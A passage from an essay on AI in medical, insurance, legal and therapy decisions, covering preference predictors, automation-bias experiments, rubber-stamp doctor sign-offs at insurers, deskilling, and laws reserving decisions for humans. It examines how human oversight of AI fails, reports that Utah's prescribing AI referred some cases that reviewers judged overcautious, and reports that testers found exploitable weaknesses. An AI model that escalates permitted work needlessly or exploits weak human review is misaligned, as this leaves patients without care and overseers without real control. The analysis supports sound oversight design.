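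The objection also applies to surrogates. When the man's daughter guesses what he would want, he is no more governing his own life than if software made the guess. Her position is stronger if he appointed her, because he exercised his autonomy by choosing who would decide. But he could have appointed a predictor in the same way. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a population-based prediction.

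Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025), two doctors at the Mayo Clinic, agree with the critics that current designs for the personalised predictor fail to respect autonomy. They suggest using AI to help people write a living will while they can still make decisions. If the software drafted answers and the patient corrected them, the will would be her own statement, and nobody would have to treat a prediction as her decision. This would not help someone who never wrote one, like the man on the ventilator, though correcting a draft is easier than filling in a blank form.

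### What families gain and lose

HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reports on a review of 40 studies, covering 2,854 surrogates, which found that deciding for a patient had negative effects on many of them that lasted months or even years. Earp and colleagues hope that a predictor would reduce this burden by making surrogates feel that the decision was not theirs alone.

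In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates, and 21 supported using predictors. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision, whatever the patient's preferences. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

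A prediction could also make the decision harder. If the software gave a 70% chance that the man would refuse ventilation, his daughter might feel she had to prove it wrong before asking the doctors to continue. Earp and colleagues answer that families already have to justify their views when doctors disagree, and could choose not to see the prediction. They add that disagreeing with it might help a surrogate notice she was acting on her own needs or financial worries. That could be useful, but also cruel to someone who was right about her father. Nobody has tested whether predictors would relieve families or add to their distress.

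Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision someone makes for the patient or who makes it. Some patients care who decides. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of people preferred to have their surrogates decide, but the margin of error ran from 17% to 90%. If a woman wants her husband to decide even if he might get it wrong, a hospital that overrules him to follow a more accurate prediction of the treatment she would want goes against her wish that he decide.

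### Whether predicting a wish is a moral decision

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the claim that following that decision is the ethical choice. Predicting the patient's decision is therefore a factual task, however uncertain, while acting on it is a moral decision. This suggests that a machine could make the prediction and leave the moral decision to people.

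But the prediction is purely factual only if the software predicts what the patient would actually have said. Earp and colleagues give the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse an injection, and say that a predictor should instead identify the treatment that fits his deeper values. Someone then has to decide which of his wishes express those values. A fear of needles is an easy case, but a refusal to become a burden on his children is much harder, because one doctor might see it as depression and another as the principle he had lived by.

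People would also have to decide how confident a prediction must be before they act on it, and whether the man's wishes should settle the matter. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors to improve best-interests decisions, in which the patient's likely wishes are one consideration among others. The man's daughter could then accept that he would probably have refused ventilation and still ask the doctors to wait another week.

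## Whether the human who signs off still decides

A hospital that used software to predict a patient's wishes or weigh his options would probably still require a doctor to approve the result. Her signature would meet that requirement, but it wouldn't show whether she had spent an hour with the record and the family or had glanced at the screen between patients and left the decision to the software.

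If a doctor approves everything the system recommends, how much that matters depends on why people wanted her there. If only results count and the system decides better than she does, her approval wastes her time but harms nobody. If she was there to catch the system's mistakes, she catches none. People who want a doctor to act on the right reasons, or to meet the patient as a fellow human being, lose the most, because the system made the decision and the doctor only signed it.

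### Accepting what is on the screen

Automation bias is easiest to measure in tasks that have a right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

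People can also fail to look for what a system hasn't flagged. If a summary leaves out a nurse's note, nothing on the page prompts the doctor to look for it.

It also matters whether a doctor sees the AI's recommendation before or after forming her own view. If she sees it first, she is likely to check it for faults, which is easier than working out what she should do. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to a view first seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate.

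What people know about a system also affects whether they question it. In *Redefining intelligence* (2025), the anthropologist Roanne van Voorst describes Dutch dermatologists who used software to estimate the risk that a mole was cancerous. They knew from pilot studies that it rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. Doctors sometimes told the screen aloud that they didn't believe it. One told van Voorst that his work began when the software gave a very high score, because he then had to find out whether the alarm was genuine.

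Staff at a laboratory in Estonia, where AI searched blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases, also told van Voorst that humans should supervise the system. But nobody she interviewed there knew what data it used or how it reached its results, and the head of department laughed at the idea that it could make a mistake. A drug company had funded the programmer who built the system and asked for an algorithm that would detect diseases the company sold or was developing treatments for. Someone had therefore made a value judgement about which diseases to look for, and the people supposedly supervising the system seemed unaware of it.

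Van Voorst saw only a few workplaces, and the Estonian staff were using the results for research, not to decide on anyone's treatment. Still, the dermatologists could check whether an alarm was false by calling the patient in and examining the mole. A doctor on the ventilator team who wrongly approved withdrawing life support might never find out, so she couldn't learn from experience which of the system's moral recommendations to distrust.

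### Two experiments on moral advice

People might be expected to guard their independence more closely on moral questions than on moles. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested this in Moscow with 165 people and 18 dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The other three groups, of about 41 people each, first heard someone or something else answer:

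- One group joined a video call with six actors posing as participants, who all gave the same answer.
- Another heard a verdict from what they believed was an AI system.
- The last heard the AI's verdict with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the recordings gave an answer that the researchers expected most people to reject.

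Venerina and colleagues scored conformity on a scale where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only verdicts. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so the AI that gave reasons apparently swayed people about as much as the unanimous actors did.

The AI also seemed to influence participants in a different way from the actors. Participants gave their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. With the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that people went along with the group in public but kept their own view. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% differed, and Venerina and colleagues conclude that these participants had changed their minds.

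According to the paper, the baseline for the conformity score came from the control group. A low score would then be a sign of independence, the opposite of how Venerina and colleagues read it. Their follow-up interviews fit their reading better, but the scores need a clearer replication. The paper also describes the actors as giving answers without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people were responding to AI or would have been just as impressed by a person who offered the same justifications.

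A doctor can also be persuaded by a good reason without failing at oversight, if she sees for herself why it matters. But there is a respectable principle to cite for almost any verdict. In the ventilator case, respect for life supports continuing treatment and respect for dignity supports stopping it. A doctor who hears only one of these principles may feel that she has thought the matter through.

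The feeling of having made the decision herself is a poor guide to whether the person who signs off actually did. Some participants who heard the AI's reasons said the reasons were helpful but still regarded the decision as entirely their own. Venerina and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

People resisted most when the AI gave only a verdict. One participant called it a soulless machine that did sums with lives, and others assumed that its makers hadn't finished training it. Another wondered whether they had misread the question, reread it, and kept their original answer, which is how a hospital would want doctors to treat a recommendation they disagree with.

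The other experiment asked what sort of adviser people want. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the United States and Britain complete a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. Three AI advisers answered each one. In one dilemma, the user has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Someone who valued caring for others above achievement would see these replies:

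| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her verdict and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares only her verdict | Go to the party | It will help your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only her reasons | Stay home and prepare | You can't look after a friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

Participants most often said they would ask the adviser that appealed to their values but argued against the verdict they were presumed to prefer. This could be encouraging for oversight, since it suggests that people want more from an adviser than confirmation of what they think. But Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred verdict from the questionnaire and didn't ask what she would do. Someone who cares a great deal about her friends may still have wanted to stay home, in which case the most popular adviser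 appealed to her values and recommended what she already wanted to do.

When participants then considered giving the advisers new tasks, their preference for the dissenting adviser weakened. They also became less willing to use any adviser as its role grew. They refused all three in 12% of choices when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. Participants with stronger values were more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or let it draft, but not significantly more likely to refuse to let it act.

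The draft is the closest of these to a doctor's sign-off, and people accepted it in nearly three-quarters of choices. They would even have let an adviser act in 60% of choices about tasks that affected others, such as screening job applicants. They were reluctant, but most of them would still have handed over most of the tasks. The choices were hypothetical, and the experiment measured which adviser people would pick, not whether they would follow its advice.

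### A second for each claim

Many American states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before refusing to pay for care as medically unnecessary. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, met this requirement with a system called PxDx. The system checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to a company doctor for denial.

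According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours of work, while five minutes a claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time over the two months. A former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 claims in ten seconds. Every month the company sent its doctors a spreadsheet showing how many cases each had handled.

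One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed an earlier test to document one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

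Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied nobody care, because it reviewed claims only after treatment. PxDx was a simple matching list that Cigna had used for over a decade, without the abilities of a modern AI system. Even a tool this simple took over the decision, because the doctors never opened the patients' files.

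Patients sued, and their case depends on whether such a signature counts as a decision. Courthouse News reports that the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of duty go ahead because Cigna's terms required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. Cigna (2025) denies that it broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026, to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

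The case also shows how hard it is for a patient to know who decided. Six people sued because they believed PxDx had rejected their claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), found on the evidence before it that the claims of three of them had never gone through PxDx.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns pressure on staff to agree with nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that the company set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length, which is less than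 five hours on a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor thought. An employee may be formally free to approve another week, but she would risk her job by doing so.

The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of those who did won. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 90% figure is not an error rate for all denials, though it is often quoted as one.

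UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that nobody uses the tool to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, including records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the case moved towards a decision over the summer on whether it can cover a whole class of patients. Neither insurer's case has gone to trial.

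### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor with plenty of time and no pressure to agree could still lose the ability to judge. People have long worried that machines deprive craft workers of their skills, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that moral skills are vulnerable in the same way. We learn to notice what matters in a situation and respond well by doing so repeatedly. If a machine takes over the situations in which we would practise, we may never acquire these skills, or may lose the ones we have. Vallor thought technology could also strengthen moral skills if people designed and used it for that purpose.

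The best-known clinical evidence concerns a perceptual skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

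The study was observational, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. Lost skill and reduced attention would both be problems for a hospital that relied on the doctors to notice what the AI missed.

Nobody has shown the same decline in moral judgement, and it would be much harder to detect because researchers can count growths but have no comparable count of the considerations a doctor failed to notice. The risk may in some ways be greater, since an endoscopist examines many patients a week, while a junior doctor may take part in only a few decisions about life support in a year. If she sees each one only after software has listed the considerations and ranked the options, she may reach a senior post without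 ever having worked through one herself. As the doctors who remember working without the software retire, oversight of it could become a formality.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial systems and for agencies and vendors to avoid accountability.

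Suppose a hospital board learned that the ventilator software it was considering gives more weight to a patient's age than to his values. The vendor could reply that a doctor always makes the final decision, and the board might be reassured and buy the software. But the doctor may not know about the weighting, and she can't correct it one patient at a time. Without the promise of oversight, the board might have insisted that the vendor fix the software or withdraw it.

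Green would make institutions responsible for oversight instead of leaving it to the person using the algorithm. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it.

Bad oversight may be a design problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions if they had to take an extra step, such as making their own choice first or waiting for the suggestion to appear. Showing them the AI's explanation helped less. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a hospital that let its doctors choose the design would probably end up with a less effective one.

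Airport software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers how many they miss. A hospital could similarly test doctors by occasionally leaving an important remark out of a summary, and reveal the test before anyone acted on the recommendation. If most doctors approved the recommendation without going back to the record, the hospital would know that its safeguard didn't work.

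Green could accept all of this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and these are ways of getting it. He objects to presuming that oversight works unless someone proves otherwise, and he seems right, at least for irreversible decisions. Designed oversight also takes time, and the savings that make an automated system attractive often come from cutting the time people spend on each case.

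### What the ventilator team would need

A doctor's approval counts as her decision only if she has the information, time, competence and authority to decide, and won't be punished for disagreeing. The team treating the man on the ventilator would meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

*Time* should be the easiest. The man has been on the ventilator for ten days, and in most cases the team can take another day to read his record, talk to the nurses and listen to his daughter. But the hospital may have bought the software to save those hours, and may already have given the doctors more patients.

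They would have only part of the information. Anyone who inspects the Amsterdam model can see how much weight it gives to age, and a doctor who knows this can allow for it. To find out what a summary left out, she has to go back to the record or ask the people who were there. She also needs to know how often the system has been wrong, and in what kinds of cases. The Dutch dermatologists knew this about their software, but the Estonian staff did not.

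*Competence* would vary within the team. A consultant who has had many such conversations with families can compare the system's judgement with her own, but a junior colleague who trained with the software may not have formed one. The hospital could protect this skill by having juniors work through some cases before they see the system's recommendation.

The doctor on duty should have the authority to continue treatment without asking anyone's permission, because the team can still stop it later. She also needs to be able to choose an option that isn't on the screen, such as a one-week trial.

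*Freedom to disagree* is the hardest to check from outside, because no hospital would announce that it punishes doctors for overriding its software. A manager who is short of beds could also discourage overrides without threatening anyone, by circulating a monthly table of override rates. Doctors may already fear being blamed if they override the system and turn out to be wrong.

The hospital could look for signs of all this by having doctors record their view before seeing the system's. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, if the doctors and the system made errors independently, exactly one of them would be wrong for about 166 patients. If the records show only five disagreements, the doctors are probably looking at the system's recommendation first or guessing what it will be.

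If the disagreements do appear, the hospital can see what the doctors did next. Deferring to the machine is often reasonable, since it would be right in most of these cases. But a doctor who defers every time, without recording why, adds only her signature to the decision. The cases to read first are those where a nurse or relative had told her something that nobody had entered into the system.

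## What law and professional rules reserve for humans

Doctors, employers, judges and soldiers already work under rules that reserve some decisions for people. Some are laws with penalties, and others are declarations that no court enforces. Depending on the rule, the person may have to read the whole file or only sign the decision.

### Medicine's general rules

The broadest rule comes from the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO (2021) adopted, which sets a standard for governments but is not a treaty. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, its central rule on this subject is that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The reason is that governments should always be able to attribute legal and ethical liability for an AI system to humans.

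The rule clearly covers an order to withdraw the man's ventilator, but what would break the rule is less clear. The words "as a rule" allow unspecified exceptions, and a hospital whose doctors approve whatever the software ranks highest has not formally ceded any decisions.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health sets out six principles, the first of which is that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions.

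The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, requires a "physician in the loop" in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). Under this requirement, a licensed doctor must review every AI output and keep final authority over it before it affects a patient's care. The statement calls the doctor's judgement "both an ethical imperative and a practical necessity". By Daniel Susskind's test, the practical reason would no longer hold if machines performed well enough, though the ethical reason might.

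The statement also makes an exception that is hard to reconcile with its main rule. It allows AI to perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, as long as humans remain accountable. Software that moves an urgent scan to the top of a radiologist's list performs a well-defined task, but it affects care before any doctor has reviewed its output. The association doesn't list the tasks it would allow, so a hospital could read the exception narrowly or very broadly.

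Its position on blame is also awkward. It states that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the doctor, but that legal liability should be shared in proportion to each party's role and not fall on one party by default. These principles are compatible if the first is about professional duty and the second is about who pays, but a doctor might still reasonably ask which one a hospital would rely on after a patient dies.

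Other parts of the statement are more useful to her. It says hospitals should track how AI recommendations relate to doctors' final decisions, which would show whether doctors disagree with the AI. But hospitals may not use data about individual doctors to penalise them or set unrealistic quotas. A manager who circulated a table of override rates to discourage overrides would probably break that rule.

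Under the statement, patients should have the right, "where feasible", to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment. It does not give them a right to ask for a decision by AI alone, so a patient who prefers AI for its lower error rate still needs a doctor's approval.

The American Medical Association's delegates took a similar position in June 2026, adopting policies to keep AI under doctors' oversight in decisions about both care and insurance coverage, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Neither association can enforce its policies as law.

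### Insurance claims in California

California law does not allow AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary for insurance purposes. Senate Bill 1120, known as the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", still lets insurers use AI in reviewing claims (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024, *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*).

California law requires a licensed professional to make an individual determination for each health plan member, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* adds that this person must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records. The law took effect on January 1, 2025. A health plan that wilfully breaks it commits a crime (California Legislature, 2024).

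This demands much more than a signature. A doctor who denied claims without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors did, could hardly say she had reviewed any patient's history. But a doctor could still glance at a file and deny the claim, and an investigator would find it hard to prove that she had not thought about it.

The bill's supporters mainly gave reasons about outcomes. One argued, on the California State Senate page of the senator who wrote the bill, that an algorithm doesn't fully know a patient's history and needs and can therefore make mistaken or biased decisions. That reason would be weaker if software could read the whole record more carefully than a hurried doctor does. The president of the California Medical Association also mentioned a doctor's compassion, which is more relevant at the bedside than in claims review, where the doctor never meets the patient.

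### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide psychotherapy. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also do administrative work and, with the client's written consent, help with records of sessions. The law does not apply to religious counselling, peer support or self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

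The law's stated aim is to protect people from unqualified providers, including AI systems. Because that aim concerns outcomes, it would justify testing machine therapists and licensing any that proved safe. But the law gives a machine no way to qualify, however good its results.

Most rules in medicine reserve decisions for humans but allow a machine to talk to the patient, as Doctronic's does in Utah. Illinois also reserves the conversation in therapy for humans, as Weizenbaum would have wanted. A client there can't buy therapy from software, even if she knows she is talking to software, consents to it, prefers it and can't afford a therapist.

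### Utah's permission to act without a doctor

In Utah, a patient's consent can allow AI to make a decision. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax existing rules for a company testing an AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also agree.

The best-known agreement concerns Doctronic, a company whose AI began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company's AI may authorise renewals itself, and the state licensing division will not treat this as unlawful practice.

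The AI may renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if the drug is on an approved list of about 190. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances such as strong painkillers. The patient proves her identity, photographs the label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If her case falls outside the guidelines, the system must pass it to a doctor. She must consent to the programme and can ask for a doctor at any point. A pharmacist who is worried about a renewal can also refer it to a doctor.

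Human review of AI prescription renewals in Utah shrinks in three phases. Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, then a monthly sample of 5–10%. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the 250-patient limit applies separately to each class of medicine.

In one clause of the agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the "named prescriber" on renewals that the AI handled, provided she had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who did not decide on it, which is the kind of arrangement the California law was written to prevent. The agreement is at least explicit about this, whereas a claims doctor who signs without reading gives the false impression that she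 decided.

#### The case for it and the doctors' objection

Doctronic bases its argument on access, noting in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and that patients who run out of medicine get worse. It adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, many doctors were not really making the decision that the old rule reserved for them.

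In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which was dated April 20, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board's head told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor.

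The state kept the programme going. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

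#### What the first results mean

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

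Out of 1,000 requests, that comes to 720 recommended renewals. Doctors would accept about 655 and want more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. In the first phase, they would catch all 65 before the patients received the medicine. In the third phase, they would review a sample of 5–10% afterward, which would include only three to six of the 65.

The 65 cases are not necessarily mistakes. A cautious reviewer may ask for a test that changes nothing, and some doctors would have renewed the same prescriptions without looking. But the 91% doesn't prove that the rest were right either, because the doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, the reviewer might have agreed only because that information was missing, as can happen when a doctor reads a misleading summary.

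These figures also come from a system that was not yet working alone. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. According to data obtained by local journalists and cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. That is about a quarter at most, well below what the 72% might suggest. Although Utah has given AI the authority to renew prescriptions, people were still doing much of the work.

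#### Whether a renewal is a moral decision

Most renewals depend on facts, such as whether a drug still works and is safe with the patient's other medicines. A few also depend on the patient's preferences. Suppose a 91-year-old woman has taken atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug on Utah's list, for 20 years. Whether she should continue depends partly on how she feels about taking a daily pill for a benefit she may not live to see.

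None of the eight steps in Doctronic's medical assessment is to ask the patient whether she still wants the treatment. Her renewal request is some evidence that she does, although she may be making it out of habit. A doctor who renews the prescription between appointments won't ask either. The old arrangement at least gave a doctor who knew her a chance to ask, though a hurried doctor could skip the question.

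#### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah is already widening the permission. On October 5, 2026, it announced three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one for refilling prescriptions, one for planning pelvic floor exercises and one for treating acne. In the exercise pilot, the AI also assigns the diagnosis codes it bases the plan on.

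The acne pilot lets AI choose a first treatment, which Doctronic's AI is not allowed to do. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's system can prescribe any of eight creams and gels. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the AI sends them. For the next 400 patients, the checks are weekly and come after the prescriptions have been sent. After that, a doctor spot-checks at least 10% a month. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. This time the company met the licensing board first, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the reviews.

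Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar cited by TechTarget, warned of "scope creep" in Doctronic's case, meaning that a vendor may significantly change a system already in use with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start. She also found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injures a patient. The contract does preserve patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

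Utah still describes its aim in terms the World Medical Association could accept. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the pilots test whether AI can widen access without replacing human medical judgement. But an AI that chose an acne cream for a patient would replace human judgement about treatment. The state's position makes sense only if it wants to reserve important decisions for humans and doesn't consider the choice of an acne cream important.

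That distinction is reasonable, and it makes the conflict between Utah and the international texts smaller than it looks. The wrong acne cream is likely to cause redness or peeling, and the patient can stop using it, whereas wrongly withdrawing a ventilator kills the patient. But the distinction doesn't determine which decisions will be reserved for humans in five years. ABC News reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, while legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

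### Jobs, loans and public services in Europe

Outside medicine, the best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application, refusing a loan or cutting off a benefit can have such effects.

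An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The regulation's preamble links such safeguards to preventing errors and discrimination, which are reasons based on outcomes. She may also value the chance to put her case to someone, even if the result stays the same.

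How far the rule reaches depends on the meaning of "solely". If a person's routine approval were enough to make a decision human, any employer could avoid the rule by having someone approve each automated decision. In two 2023 cases, European courts looked at who decided in practice, not just at who had authority. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. An appeal court in Amsterdam ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, because it considered the human involvement little more than symbolic.

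Article 22 also covers hospitals. A solely automated decision that relies on health data generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. European law therefore lets a competent patient consent to such a decision, while the World Medical Association's statement does not.

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It classes many uses of AI in hiring, dismissal, public benefits and courts as "high-risk". Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can:

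- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14, which covers human oversight, doesn't require anyone to exercise independent judgement in each case, except that two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on certain kinds of remote biometric identification. It mostly ensures that a person can intervene, so an official who accepted every recommendation for a year might still comply with it.

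The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will start in December 2027 for uses such as employment, benefits and courts, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices.

### Courts

Official guidance for judges in England and Wales permits them to use AI for tasks such as summarising documents, but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for anything produced in their name. The reasons are largely practical, since chatbots invent cases and may leak confidential information. The preamble to the EU's AI Act sets out a firmer principle, that the final decision in a case must remain a human activity.

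In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court adopted the least conditional rule, which bars AI from replacing judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference, judges may decline to use it, and those who decide a case are responsible for the decision. Because the ban doesn't depend on how well AI performs, it is the clearest official example of a process-based rule. The court has still encouraged Chinese courts to use AI widely to advise judges.

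American courts already sentence people with the help of software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that the judge had considered a risk score whose workings the manufacturer kept secret. The state's supreme court ruled that judges could consider such scores, even over a defendant's objection, as long as the scores came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence. It is very hard to prove that a score determined a sentence when the judge gives other reasons.

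One experiment suggests that AI might judge cases differently from human judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Both experiments varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy, while GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, much as law students had. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge failed.

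This result could count for or against the machine, depending on whether one thinks judges should apply the law without favour or show mercy. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what judging is for. The experiment also used a single appeal about guilt, so it shows little about sentencing, where judges have more freedom and can often properly consider a defendant's circumstances.

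### The use of force

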